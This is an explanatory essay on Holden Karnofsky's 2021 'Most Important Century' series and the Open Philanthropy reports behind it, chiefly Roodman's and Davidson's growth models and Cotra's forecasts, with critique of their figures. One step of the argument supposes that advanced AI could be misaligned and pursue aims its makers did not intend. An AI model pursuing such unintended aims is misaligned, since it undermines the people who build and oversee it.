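# Holden Karnofsky's "Most Important Century" series (2021) and the Open Philanthropy reports behind it

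## The series, its author and its argument in outline

The "Most Important Century" series is a set of posts that Holden Karnofsky, an American grantmaker and charity researcher, published in 2021 on his personal blog, Cold Takes. Karnofsky argued that the twenty-first century could be the most important one humanity will ever have, and that advanced artificial intelligence is the most likely way for that to happen. He thought AI could speed up science and technology so much that a future most people expect to be thousands of years away, with civilisation spreading through the galaxy, would begin before 2100. He thought this could turn out in many different ways, not all of them good, and that people alive today may have some influence over the outcome.

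The posts mostly summarize hundreds of pages of technical reports on economic growth, the computing power of the brain, the record of past AI predictions and similar questions. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the funder that Karnofsky then ran as co-chief executive, wrote most of these reports.

### Karnofsky and the Worldview Investigations team

Karnofsky had spent most of his career on quite different problems. In 2007 he and Elie Hassenfeld left an investment firm to start GiveWell, which looks for charities with strong evidence behind them, mainly in global health. Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It takes more risks with its grants than GiveWell does, and has been called Coefficient Giving since November 2025. Both organisations have close ties to effective altruism, a movement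 that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Karnofsky conceded on the series' summary page, Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series*, that his thesis has "a wacky, sci-fi feel" and is very far from where he had expected to end up.

Open Philanthropy gave away hundreds of millions of dollars partly on the basis of strange beliefs, so it had a practical reason to check them. According to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's retrospective, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the organisation was starting a Worldview Investigations team when he joined full-time at the beginning of 2019. The team, which Carlsmith later led, was to examine and write down the key beliefs behind Open Philanthropy's choice of causes, with special attention to how much is at stake in work on very powerful AI.

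Carlsmith remembered an early summary of the hypotheses: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." "Soon" refers to how many years remain before such AI exists, and Ajeya Cotra, Tom Davidson and Carlsmith each wrote a report relevant to this question. "Big" refers to how much AI would change the economy and the world, which Davidson and David Roodman addressed in reports on growth. "Bad" refers to catastrophic risk, where Carlsmith wrote about AI systems that seek power. "Fast" refers to how quickly AI would go from fairly capable to overwhelmingly capable. The series had the least to draw on here, because Davidson did not publish his report on the subject until 2023. Karnofsky left it among his open questions.

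The team held itself to an unusual standard of openness. It wanted a thoughtful outsider who trusted neither Open Philanthropy's staff nor its advisers to be able to follow its views on AI, and then either agree or point out the mistake. Carlsmith recalled that the model was GiveWell's public write-ups on the cost-effectiveness of anti-malarial bednets, which a sceptic can at least spot-check. The team wanted to make this kind of scrutiny possible even though it knew that most of its potential audience would never read the reports so closely.

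Karnofsky gives his account of how the reports came about in the e-book of the series, Cold Takes' *"Most Important Century" Series*. Some years earlier, he and some colleagues had come to suspect that the hypothesis was true, and they wanted to look for a fatal flaw before acting on it too much. They tried talking to AI researchers and economists, but their versions of the arguments, mostly picked up from other people, were too vague for anyone to refute. So they commissioned the reports, and then outside reviews of the reports. By the end of this process, Karnofsky believed the hypothesis more strongly than he had at the start.

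### Publication and purpose

Cold Takes opened in July 2021. In its *First Post* (2021), Karnofsky announced a series of about ten pieces on this theme, alongside others on innovation, ethics and whether life has improved over time. Karnofsky's *"Most important century" series: roadmap* (2021), which outlines the argument, is dated 30 June, and he added links to it as the posts came out. The first instalment, *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* (2021), appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, on 13 July. The second-to-last, *How to make the best of the most important century?* (2021), followed on 14 September, and the summary page is dated 24 September.

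In the roadmap, Karnofsky promises eleven posts. That number is correct if one counts the three instalments on digital people as one post and leaves out a guest post on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. The e-book adds seven supplementary pieces, including two on what he had come to see as weak points in his argument.

Karnofsky released the series as web pages, a podcast series, a printable PDF titled *The Most Important Century*, a free ePub file, and a Kindle book at 99 cents, the lowest price he could set. The whole series was also available as a single long podcast episode, *The "most important century" series (consolidated)*. A moderator of LessWrong, a forum where people have discussed risks from AI for many years, reposted Karnofsky's pieces there with permission, one every four days.

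Karnofsky gave two reasons for writing. He thought the possibility was getting too little attention and investment, particularly from people who want to make the world better, and he wanted either to change that or to attract more criticism that could change his mind. He explained the second reason using Cunningham's Law, an internet adage that the best way to get a right answer is to post a wrong one. He wrote on Cold Takes that people with devastating counterarguments might find the hypothesis too silly to engage with, but would have reason to speak up if it became better known and more influential. He therefore thought that making it more credible was the right next step for him, even if his only goal were to learn that it is false.

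The argument that publicity serves believers and doubters equally well is a little too convenient, because it never gives anyone a reason to hold back. A popular series also wins over sympathisers at least as readily as it draws out critics. Still, Karnofsky had already paid specialists to review the reports, which is the more obvious test, and he did not ask anyone to promote a hypothesis they thought wrong.

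### Transformative AI and PASTA

Karnofsky defined transformative AI as "AI powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future." His examples of earlier transformative events are the emergence of humans, the Agricultural Revolution and, most recently, the Industrial Revolution. The definition covers any AI with consequences on that scale, however it works internally and whether or not it resembles a person.

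For most of the series, Karnofsky had in mind one kind of AI, which he called PASTA, for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement. PASTA can essentially automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology, whether as one system or as many working together. He coined the term partly to avoid "artificial general intelligence", a phrase with a lot of baggage. An AI that could do research but was useless at much else would be enough for his argument.

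He also sketched how PASTA might come about with the methods of 2021. In machine learning, engineers have a network of artificial neurons attempt a task repeatedly, and strengthen or weaken its connections according to how each attempt turns out, instead of writing step-by-step instructions. In principle, an AI could play a game called "cause scientific and technological advancement", with moves such as downloading papers and designing experiments, while a panel of human judges rates its progress. Karnofsky called this wildly impractical and expected something more piecemeal: some AIs that learn to write papers or critique blueprints, others that learn to judge whether a paper is original or contains errors, and "manager" AIs that allocate the work. Separate businesses might develop these without a common plan, until together the AIs could do everything in research that used to need a human.

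The word "all" in the definition matters because if AI could do 99% of the work of research and people still had to do the rest, people might still set the pace. Karnofsky later called this the weakest point in the series.

His sources also differ in what they forecast. Cotra's report covers transformative AI, Davidson's report on starting probabilities covers artificial general intelligence, and the survey of AI researchers covers "human-level machine intelligence". Karnofsky put the results in one table and explained in an endnote that each target is at least as demanding as PASTA, so the figures should, if anything, understate the chance of PASTA. That seems a fair simplification, though readers who skip the endnotes won't know he made it.

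### The argument in ten steps

The roadmap groups the posts under a few broad headings. The premises below set out the argument in roughly the order of the posts.

1. Our era is already unusual. If civilisation ever spreads through the galaxy, then people alive now are among the earliest of a staggering number, and this is so whether the spreading starts in 100 years or in 100,000. Karnofsky reasoned this out himself, with help from a paper on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why a galaxy with so many stars shows no sign of anyone else.

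2. Growth cannot go on as it is. At 2% a year for another 8,200 years, the world would need to sustain several economies the size of today's for every atom in the galaxy, so he expected stagnation, explosion or collapse instead. The calculation is his version of one from the blog *Overcoming Bias*.

3. A technology that multiplies minds could set off the explosion, because more minds have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and the extra output pays for more minds. Roodman's and Davidson's reports on growth stand behind this.

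4. The result could be stable as well as strange. Digital people, meaning conscious people who exist as software and can run at different speeds or make copies of themselves, could fill the galaxy and fix its rulers or values for billions of years. Here Karnofsky relied largely on his own reasoning, and for details on *The Age of Em*, a book by the economist Robin Hanson.

5. PASTA would have much the same effect without anyone copying a human mind. This is an inference from the third step, and it leans on the same models of growth.

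6. PASTA might be misaligned, which is to say that it might pursue aims its makers did not intend, and those aims could then shape the long-run future. The guest post makes the case, and an endnote refers readers to Carlsmith's longer report on power-seeking AI.

7. The idea does not start out too improbable to consider. Davidson's report on starting probabilities, which uses almost no information about AI itself, supplies the main figures.

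8. Transformative AI is more likely than not this century. The main support is Bio Anchors, Cotra's 2020 report, in which she compared the cost of training AI with quantities taken from biology. The survey of AI researchers points to similar dates.

9. The lack of an expert consensus is no reason to wait for one. This is Karnofsky's own judgement about how to act on questions that have no field of experts.

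10. People should therefore be vigilant. He had no report to lean on here, and did not pretend that anyone knows which actions would help.

Nearly all the in-house research concerns steps 2, 3, 7 and 8, which cover whether growth could explode and when the AI might arrive. Steps 4 and 6, which extend the argument from a very large economic event to one that matters for billions of years, had much less research supporting them in 2021.

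Karnofsky set out two views of what to do about the prospect of something like PASTA. On the "caution" view, the worst outcomes come from building it in haste, so countries and companies should slow down and coordinate. On the "competition" view, what matters is who builds it first, so people should help the right country or company to win. Actions that look urgent on one view often look harmful on the other. Karnofsky took both views seriously but feared that people would overrate competition, because helping the good guys beat the bad guys is more exciting than avoiding a shared disaster, and often pays better.

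He did pick out some things that seemed useful either way: technical research on alignment, research on the open strategic questions, work towards governments with better values, and getting more people to take the whole picture seriously. He closed with a "call to vigilance" instead of the usual call to action. He wanted readers to take whatever robustly good actions were open to them and otherwise put themselves in a position to act well later, rather than rush to do something and then move on.

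### The probabilities

Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. If it arrived, he thought there was at least a 50% chance that digital people, misaligned AI or something else would soon become the main force in world events, instead of humans as we know them. If that happened too, he thought there was at least a 50% chance that this new main force would be able to create a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation lasting billions of years.

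For the century as a whole the multiplication is short:

2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, or about 33%

1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, or about 17%

In the same post on Cold Takes, Karnofsky put the odds of his hypothesis, loosely stated, at 15–30%. An endnote ties this range to the two further steps, so its two ends are estimates for different claims, not a margin of error around one estimate. The upper figure is the probability that this is the most important century for humanity, because it is the last in which humans as we know them can shape what follows. The lower figure is the probability that it is the most important century for all intelligent life in the galaxy. Both are slightly below the products, which are minimums because he wrote "at least" twice. He said elsewhere that he did not mean these numbers to be precise.

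If the two 50% steps hold whatever the year of arrival, the same sum for his earlier dates comes out like this:

| Transformative AI by | Chance of its arrival | Humans no longer the main force | Stable galaxy-wide civilisation possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | over 10% | over 5% | over 2.5% |
| 2060 | about 50% | about 25% | about 12.5% |
| 2100 | about 67% | about 33% | about 17% |

The final figure depends far more on the last two steps than on the first. In a supplementary post, Karnofsky said he could be somewhat sympathetic to someone who put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 as low as one in three, and would have trouble following anyone who went above 90%. Those two values give results of about 8% and about 22%, which differ by a factor of less than three. If a reader instead accepts his two thirds but gives each of the later steps a one in ten chance, the result is about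 0.7%. Most of the research went into forecasting arrival dates, but that forecast could be quite wrong without much harm to the conclusion.

Karnofsky's estimates have a further implication that he did not draw out. In the opening post he listed reasons why humanity and its successors might never spread through the galaxy, and judged that together they probably add up to more than 50%, which leaves less than an even chance that it ever happens. If at least one chance in six belongs to this century, then roughly a third or more of the probability he gave to a galaxy-wide civilisation depends on the next eighty years, out of a possible future of billions. (The comparison is rough, because the one in six is for being *able* to create such a civilisation.) That is a very strong claim about timing, much stronger than "15–30%" suggests on its own.

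His wording was not always as careful as his numbers. In the roadmap he reasonably writes of "a good chance". But he opens the final post by saying that the series has argued for a "high probability" that the coming decades will see PASTA, then a productivity explosion, and then the seed of a stable galaxy-wide civilisation. His endnote to that phrase repeats only the forecasts for transformative AI. His estimate of two thirds for the first of these developments is a high probability, but his estimate for all three together was closer to one in six.

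### His interests

Karnofsky states on the *About (+highlights)* page of his blog, Cold Takes, that all opinions are his own. But beside his table of forecasting methods he noted, "for transparency", that many of the reports were Open Philanthropy analyses and that he was the organisation's co-CEO. Six of the nine documents in the table came from Open Philanthropy, which had commissioned them to guide its own grants for the benefit of the long-run future. Karnofsky was therefore summarising evidence that an organisation he co-led had paid for and was using to decide how to spend its money.

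In the acknowledgements on Cold Takes, Karnofsky thanked "my wife Daniela Amodei" for reading the earliest drafts. He did not mention there that she had co-founded Anthropic, a company set up in 2021 to develop advanced AI. He traced a huge amount of his thinking to her brother Dario Amodei, another Anthropic co-founder, and to the researchers Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano. Karnofsky was also on the board of OpenAI, a rival developer, from 2017 to 2021.

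None of this shows that he skewed an estimate. The claim that AI will matter more than anything else suits people founding an AI company, but his warnings against racing to build it suit them less. His personal blog and his job were never fully separate. In the last post, he asked interested readers to fill in a form about their skills and interests, because in his job he often looked for a particular kind of person to work for a grantee or advise on a topic.

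## Economic growth: two reports and the story of the Duplicator

Karnofsky's case for an economic explosion draws on two Open Philanthropy reports. David Roodman fitted an equation to 12,000 years of world output, and the resulting curve reached infinity in the middle of this century. Tom Davidson then examined whether economic theory supports such a forecast, and under what conditions AI could cause that kind of growth. Karnofsky retold their findings in two posts. "The Duplicator" describes a machine that copies people, and "This Can't Go On" argues that growth at today's pace has to end.

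### Twelve thousand years of output

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, studied gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He was interested in the economy's tendency to grow faster as it got larger. Money in a savings account grows exponentially, earning the same percentage whether the balance is small or large. GWP has grown superexponentially, meaning that the percentage itself has risen. It doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas the earliest doublings must have taken thousands of years.

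The output series begins in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion, in 1990 dollars, and ends at $73.6 trillion. The first figure is 4 million people multiplied by $400, an estimate of what a person needs to subsist for a year. Nobody measured output at the time, so most of the early series is a population estimate converted into dollars.

In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the technical paper behind the post, Roodman (2020) explained how he filled the gaps. He had income estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison for the years 1, 1000 and 1500 onwards. Between the earlier dates, he assumed that income per person moved in step with population. One awkward result is that income per person falls slightly, from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, although historians think that average income in Europe rose after the Black Death. He gave the oldest observations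 about a third of the weight of modern ones because the published error margins run from ±1% for 2000 to ±75% for the year 1 and ±100% for 10,000 BCE.

### Why the equation reaches infinity

Without its terms for depreciation and random shocks, the equation is short:

growth rate = s × Y^B

Y is GWP, and s reflects how much output people reinvest and how well the investment works. The exponent B measures how strongly the growth rate responds to the size of the economy. If B is zero, size makes no difference and growth is exponential. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05.

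With B at 0.55, doubling the economy multiplies its growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, so each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. Relative to the first, the doubling times form the geometric series 1 + 0.68 + 0.68² + …, which is endless but has a finite sum of about 3.2. If the first doubling takes 20 years, infinitely many doublings fit into about 63 years.

The equation also implies that the time remaining is 1 / (B × current growth rate). Counting from 2019, that is about 26 years at 7% growth, which gives 2045, and about 61 years at 3%, which gives 2080. Roodman's median date of 2047 is close to the first because, as Davidson (2021) noted in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, the model's median prediction for growth in 2020 was 7%, about double the actual recent rate. Davidson built a variant that starts from actual recent growth. Its median year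 for growth to pass 30% is 2082, with an 80% range of 2035 to 2870, compared with a median of 2043 in Roodman's version.

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues made a similar forecast. They fitted the same kind of curve to world population and, evidently half-joking, predicted that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That date is now only weeks away, and the forecast was clearly wrong, since population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved.

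Roodman hoped that adding randomness would soften the result. He borrowed methods from the pricing of financial options so that a chance event, such as a plague or the invention of the wheel a thousand years early, could affect the rest of a simulated history. The economy takes off by 3000 BCE in one simulation and still hasn't by 5000 CE in others. But when he started the simulations from 2019, the chance that output would never reach infinity was about 1 in 10^69, and the 95% range for the year it would do so was 2047 plus or minus 16 years. That range doesn't account for the possibility that the equation itself is wrong, which is surely the largest uncertainty.

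The equation has some theory behind it. In the growth models that Robert Solow made famous, technology improves at a fixed rate that nothing else in the economy affects, and this keeps growth steady. Roodman let people invest in technology as they do in factories and schools, and growth was no longer steady. His illustration starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output. Suppose all four double over a generation. Doubling the workers, machines and skills would double output on its own, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. With four times as much output to reinvest, each input grows by 4 in the next generation instead of 1, from 2 to 6. The inputs have tripled, so output is multiplied by 3 × 3, rising from 4 to 36.

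### How well the model fits

The model's fit looks impressive at first. Roodman ran 10,000 simulated histories starting in 10,000 BCE, and actual history stays mostly between their 40th and 60th percentiles. On his graph, the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as small deviations from a straight line.

But those simulations come from a model that he had already fitted to the whole record. He also tried a harder test, fitting the model only to data before a given date and then checking the next observation. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the model's predictions from earlier data. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though by then the model was fitted to some data from the industrial revolution. Observations since 1990 have all been low. If the model were right, its errors would be random, but it underestimates the nineteenth century and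 overestimates the recent past, both of which have much better data than antiquity.

Roodman's date is fairly stable across different choices about which observations to include, with medians of 2041, 2047 and 2060. Fitting the equation to population alone pushes the date to 2175. The equation fails badly when fitted to income per person, with the median simulated history exploding by 6600 BCE. With a starting point a million years ago, the fitted model gave humanity a 98% chance of never taking off.

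Roodman did not think output would become infinite. He took an infinity as a sign that a model no longer applies and that something it ignores has begun to matter. For instance, innovations take time to spread, people change their behaviour when circumstances change, and the economy needs energy and natural resources. When he added a stock of resources that economic activity depletes, the simulated economy took off about a thousand years sooner, then exhausted the resources and fell to nothing. In an earlier draft, Roodman (2020) wrote that the model's good fit suggests an unstable human system more than one destined to rise.

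### What Davidson set out to test

Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, asked a narrower question, whether growth of more than 30% a year ("explosive growth") could happen this century. He notes that the world economy doubles every 20 to 30 years at 3% growth, and every two or three years at 30%. He took up the question because Cotra's draft report gave transformative AI, defined as AI that pushes world growth to 20–30% a year, about an 80% chance of arriving by 2100. If economics gave good grounds for expecting 3% growth until then, those would also be good grounds for rejecting her forecast.

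Income per person in the richest countries has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years with no sign of speeding up, but world output has accelerated over 10,000 years. Davidson called forecasts that extend the first trend the "standard story" and those that extend the second the "explosive growth story". He also described an "ignorance story" for people who trust neither. On this view, growth has risen a great deal in the past for reasons nobody fully understands, so we shouldn't rule out another rise.

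The models behind these stories differ in whether they explain technological progress. Most papers that project growth to 2100 assume that technology will improve at a constant rate, so they provide no evidence on whether it will. In semi-endogenous models, technology improves through the work of researchers and ideas get harder to find, so steady progress requires ever more researchers. Davidson put a probability of about 75% on these models being the right explanation of growth since 1900. They imply that income growth should slow, because population growth is slowing and growth in the number of researchers should slow with it.

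He had expected to find good reasons why growth should stay exponential, and mostly didn't. In many models, growth stays exponential only if some parameter has exactly the right value, and the slightest change sends it towards infinity or zero. This is evidence against the idea that 2% a year is the natural state of an economy, but it supports stagnation just as well as explosive growth.

### When the feedback accelerates

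In the explosive models, more output supports more people, more people have more ideas, and better ideas raise output again. Davidson calls an input "accumulable" if more output leads to more of it. His condition for accelerating growth is increasing returns to these inputs, meaning that doubling all of them more than doubles output.

Ideas make this possible, because any number of people can use the same idea at once. If an economy builds a second copy of every factory and hires a second set of workers, output doubles, because both sets of workers can use the same designs. If the designs also improve, output more than doubles.

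The feedback loop broke down around 1880. As countries grew richer, people began to have fewer children (the demographic transition) and extra output went into higher incomes, so labour stopped being accumulable. Growth in the leading economies steadied because capital and technology together did not have increasing returns. Davidson's central claim is that AI able to replace human workers would make labour accumulable again, since people could use output to build more AI.

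To model the possibility that ideas get harder to find, Davidson used a standard equation in which the technology gained each year equals A^φ × X, where A is the level of technology and X is research effort. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated φ at −2.1 from 80 years of American data. Dividing by A gives technology's percentage growth rate, A^(−3.1) × X. Each time technology doubles, it therefore takes about 8.6 times as much research to keep it growing at the same rate.

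For growth to accelerate, the loop has to produce new minds fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. A simple model is a farming society with a fixed amount of land, where a fixed proportion of people have ideas and the population grows until everyone is back at subsistence. If land accounts for a share β of output, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 1/β per cent more people. Growth accelerates if 1/β is greater than 1 − φ, which is 3.1 on Bloom's estimate. Roodman gave natural resources a share of 0.1 in his simulations, which makes 1/β 10, well above 3.1. With a share of one third, 1/β would be 3, and growth would narrowly fail to accelerate. So harder ideas need not stop an explosion, but whether they do depends on the values of β and φ.

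Full automation makes the condition much easier to meet. If machines can do every task, then output is A × K, where A is the level of technology and K is the stock of machines. Reinvesting a share s of output makes that stock grow at a rate of sA − δ, where δ is the rate at which machines wear out. Every improvement in A raises this rate, so growth accelerates as long as technology keeps improving, however slowly. Once technology reaches its physical ceiling, growth settles at a constant rate that could still be very high.

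### The objections and the odds

Most economists would not expect any of this. In the survey Davidson used, experts' average forecast for growth in income per person to 2100 was 2.1% a year, and every expert gave at least a 90% chance that growth would average less than 5%. He pointed out that they did not specialise in long-run forecasting, and that the survey had shown them twentieth-century growth rates but nothing about the longer acceleration or AI. These are fair points about why economists might have overlooked explosive growth, but they don't show that the economists would have agreed with him if they had considered it.

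He was less impressed by the objection that no country has ever grown at anything like 30%. The same reasoning in 1750 would have ruled out the 3% growth of the twentieth century. Growth took about 6,000 years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, and rather more than 150 years to rise from there to 3%. This history is evidence against treating the past range as a hard limit, but it gives little reason to expect the next tenfold rise by any particular date.

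The economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of a growth explosion led by information technology. Five of his seven tests on American data showed no movement towards one, and the other two showed movement so slow that the explosion would not arrive until around 2100. Davidson therefore lowered his probability of explosive growth before 2040, but hardly changed his view of the second half of the century. He thought machine learning could be growing fast long before it showed up in such broad figures.

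Bottlenecks are the most serious difficulty. Philippe Aghion and colleagues built a model in which every task is essential to some degree, so the tasks people can't automate limit how fast the economy grows. In Davidson's example, even if baking and cheesemaking are completely automated, the supply of cheese sandwiches still depends on how fast someone can put them together. Something similar happened with farming, which became vastly more productive but shrank to a small part of rich economies because people had enough to eat and spent their money on other things.

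How much automation can raise output depends heavily on the share of work left for people. Suppose an economy needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, AI does some of them with almost no human labour, and everyone who used to do those tasks moves to the rest. If the remaining tasks took 10% of all labour before, output can rise at most tenfold.

| Share of labour in tasks AI cannot do | Most that output can rise | Years of 30% growth this allows |
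|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | under 3 |
| 10% | 10 times | about 9 |
| 1% | 100 times | about 18 |

These are the limits in a strict case, since in practice people can often reorganise work to avoid a slow step. Davidson drew the same general conclusion: a few stubborn tasks would stop growth from rising without limit, but there might still be a burst of explosive growth before they began to bite. If people kept automating a larger and larger fraction of what remained, growth could even go on accelerating without automation ever being complete. A burst that multiplied output by ten would transform the world. It would also fall a very long way short of the physical limits that Karnofsky had in mind. (Whether AI must automate every task in research itself is a separate matter.)

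Even if all work were automated, growth might still be delayed by regulation, the extraction and transport of materials, and experiments that can't be sped up. Davidson thought it less than 50% likely that some bottleneck would prevent 30% growth, but he said he had spent very little time on the question, which is weak support for an estimate that matters so much. He argued that businesses sometimes grow at 30% a year under human managers, that whole countries have grown at 10% while catching up, and that a single country willing to remove its bottlenecks would be enough.

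In his conclusion, Davidson put the probability of explosive growth this century at more than 10%. He multiplied a more than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a more than one-in-three chance that it then causes explosive growth. The 10% is a lower bound, and elsewhere in the report he gave his actual estimate as about 30%. Without such AI, he was most inclined to expect growth to slow.

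That 30% is less than half the two-thirds probability Karnofsky gave to transformative AI by 2100. Davidson and Karnofsky were estimating different things, since Karnofsky's definition doesn't specify a growth rate. But Karnofsky also expected PASTA to cause an explosion in productivity. Anyone who holds both views needs either a figure above one third for Davidson's second step or a reason why scientific progress could explode without economic output doing the same.

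### The Duplicator

To explain the feedback to readers who don't know economics, Karnofsky borrowed the Duplicator from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*. Calvin walks into the machine and two Calvins walk out. In the version on Cold Takes, the copy is an adult with the same memories and abilities as the original, and making one costs something but not much. The biochemist Jennifer Doudna could use copies to pursue every experiment she has no time for, and send others into physics and computer science. One of Beyoncé's copies would probably make better music than the original, and could then copy herself.

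This is Davidson's argument with the Duplicator in place of AI robots. Davidson's report has a table of three periods: before 1880, when the loop from ideas to output to people was running; since 1880, when it was broken; and a future with AI robots, when it runs again. Karnofsky's table has the same three rows. But Karnofsky wrote that growth has been constant "over the last few hundred years", whereas Davidson found that it rose substantially over the past 300 years and levelled off only around 1900. The difference matters because the explanation depends on growth levelling off when families got smaller.

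The illustrated example in the post goes like this. Two units of food support two people. Each has an idea that doubles the food supply, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 units, which support eight people. Each of these has an idea that multiplies the supply by 1.5:

8 × 1.5^8 ≈ 205

The example ends with 205 people and 205 ideas. It shows a feedback loop clearly but depends on strong assumptions: that each idea multiplies total output by a fixed factor, that no two people have the same idea, and that a person's idea is worth as much among 205 people as among eight. Karnofsky allowed for ideas getting weaker, since the factor drops from 2 to 1.5 between the first round and the second, but he did not say how fast they could weaken before explosive growth stopped.

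In the second round, each idea adds 50%. The table shows what happens in the third round if that gain stays the same, halves, or falls to a quarter each time the population doubles.

| What happens to the gain from each idea | Food units after the third round | What happens after that |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 50% | about 3 × 10^38 | Growth accelerates without limit |
| Halves when population doubles | about 10,800 | Output rises about 55-fold every round |
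| Falls to a quarter when population doubles | about 240 | Each round adds a few dozen units |

In the middle case, growth is extremely fast but exponential. In the last, it is slower than exponential, even though more people have more ideas each time. More minds are therefore not enough to guarantee explosive growth. Karnofsky did say that the growth models predict acceleration "under plausible assumptions", and Davidson's report gives reasons to think those assumptions hold. The food-units illustration doesn't show that the result depends on them.

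The Duplicator also implicitly removes the bottleneck problem, because a copy of a person can do everything that a person can, so there are no tasks the copies can't do. With AI, most of the difficulty is in building systems that can do the same. The thought experiment shows what would follow if a technology could fully replace people in the economy, but not whether AI will be that technology.

Karnofsky suggested that if the Duplicator were real, the economy might return to its historical acceleration, which on Roodman's curve loosely implies an infinitely large economy some time in the next century. He added that this can't happen, but that the economy might double every year or month before reaching physical limits.

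### What the atoms prove

"This Can't Go On" is about those limits. If the world economy grows at 2% a year, it doubles about every 35 years. Over 8,200 years this gives:

1.02^8200 ≈ 3 × 10^70

The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time. So the economy would need to get at least three times today's world output from every atom. Karnofsky allowed that one can imagine technology this good, but he wouldn't bet on it. Energy would run short sooner. If energy use grew by 2.3% a year, people would be using the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500 years.

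In other words, the economy has about 234 doublings left. They would last 8,200 years at 2% growth a year and about 620 years at 30%. If output doubled every month, they would run out in under 20 years.

The conclusion that growth must slow at some time in the next several thousand years seems right, and it doesn't depend on a theory of growth or a forecast about AI. Economic value isn't made of atoms, and people can pay more for a better song that uses no more matter than a bad one. But it is hard to see how improvements in quality could keep growth from slowing for that long.

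The limit on atoms does not show that growth will explode before it slows. Growth could decline gently over the next two centuries, or continue at 2% until the year 9000 and then fade, without exceeding that limit. The argument also gives little reason to expect steady growth to end this century. If the end were equally likely to come in any of the next 82 centuries, the chance of its coming in this one would be a little over 1%. Karnofsky inferred from the calculation only that this is probably at least one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries there will ever be. To argue for a serious chance of an explosion soon, he needed Roodman's curve or Davidson's theory.

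Karnofsky did not think stagnation was the most likely of the three outcomes, which were stagnation, explosion and collapse. He reasoned that the chart of world output shows growth "accelerating dramatically", so an explosion would arguably be "right on trend". This is the claim that depends most on the ancient data.

### The dispute over ancient growth

Davidson thought the figures from before modern times were so uncertain that growth might have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1600 CE. The researcher Ben Garfinkel studied the question at greater length and doubted that growth had been accelerating before the industrial revolution. He proposed that the growth rate rose in a single slow step between about 1500 and 1900, with no long acceleration to fit a curve to.

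Roodman's checks on his data don't settle this. When he moved all the observations towards the bottom of their error ranges, the projected date of infinite output shifted only from 2047 to 2050, and when he moved them towards the top, it shifted only to 2043. Davidson left out the older data, and the model still gave a more than 50% chance of explosive growth by 2100 if the series began in 1300 or earlier. But any series in which growth starts low and ends high will give a forecast of this kind, so the date can be stable even if the smooth mechanism behind the equation is mistaken.

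Some independent evidence supports the mechanism. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that were isolated from one another for some 10,000 years: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population at the start, as expected if more people produce more ideas. With five regions, a perfect match would happen by chance once in 120 times. This is suggestive, but the regions differed in many ways besides population, and Davidson wrote that other explanations still needed to be explored. He cited Roodman's own finding that growth in the industrial revolution was faster than the model allows as evidence on the other side.

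Davidson concluded that increasing returns probably played an important part in long-run growth, along with structural changes around the industrial revolution. He added that anyone who thinks growth sped up in a single step would still need to explain why another could not happen. That is reasonable, but a single past step is much weaker evidence for explosive growth this century than ten millennia of acceleration would be.

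Karnofsky acknowledged the dispute on Cold Takes. In "The Duplicator" he called the models "a reasonably good fit" to the last 5,000 years, noted in brackets that this was open to debate, and linked to a supplementary note on how the debate could change his conclusions. "This Can't Go On" has no such warning beside its chart. The history of science has no equivalent of GWP, so he used Isaac Asimov's chronology of discoveries, which devotes 553 of its 654 pages to the years after 1500. That must reflect both faster progress and how much more we know about recent inventors.

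### What the posts left out

Karnofsky kept the main mechanism, the explanation of why growth levelled off, and the warning that infinity is a mathematical abstraction. The main text of the two posts omits a good deal else:

- Davidson's probability of explosive growth, whether as "more than 10%" or as "about 30%".
- His view that growth will probably slow if advanced AI does not arrive, and the reason for it, which is that slower population growth means fewer new researchers.
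- The poor performance of Roodman's model on the industrial revolution and on growth since 1990, and its prediction of 7% growth for 2020.
- Davidson's adjusted version of the model, which moves the median year for explosive growth from 2043 to 2082.
- The possibility that a few tasks resistant to automation could cut an explosion short.
- The economists' survey and Nordhaus's tests, both of which count against explosive growth in the near future.
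- Davidson's doubts about why acceleration stopped. He thought smaller families the best explanation but took seriously the possibility that ideas had simply become harder to find.
- Roodman's simulation in which growth destroys the resources it depends on. Karnofsky did include collapse among his three futures, but wrote that the charts don't suggest it, while Roodman took the same long record as a sign that the economy could plunge as well as soar.

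## Biological anchors: from a technical forecast to a layperson's summary

The growth reports are about what advanced AI would do to the economy. Karnofsky relied mainly on Bio Anchors to estimate when such AI might exist. In that report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI model ("TAI") and when someone would be able to pay for it. One of her biological reference points, or anchors, is the computation a human brain does as a person grows up. Her central estimate of the date was 2050.

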